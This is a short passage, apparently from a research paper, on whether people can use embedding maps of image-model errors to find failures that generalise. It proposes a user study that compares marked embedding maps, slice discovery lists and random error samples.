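None of these experiments tested whether people can use a whole map to find a failure that also occurs on other images. Plumb and colleagues could often see planted failures on their maps, but they knew what to look for. Researchers could test this more directly by giving one group an embedding map with the errors marked, another the lists from a slice discovery method, and a third a random sample of errors. Everyone would describe the failures they saw, and the researchers would test the descriptions on newly gathered images.
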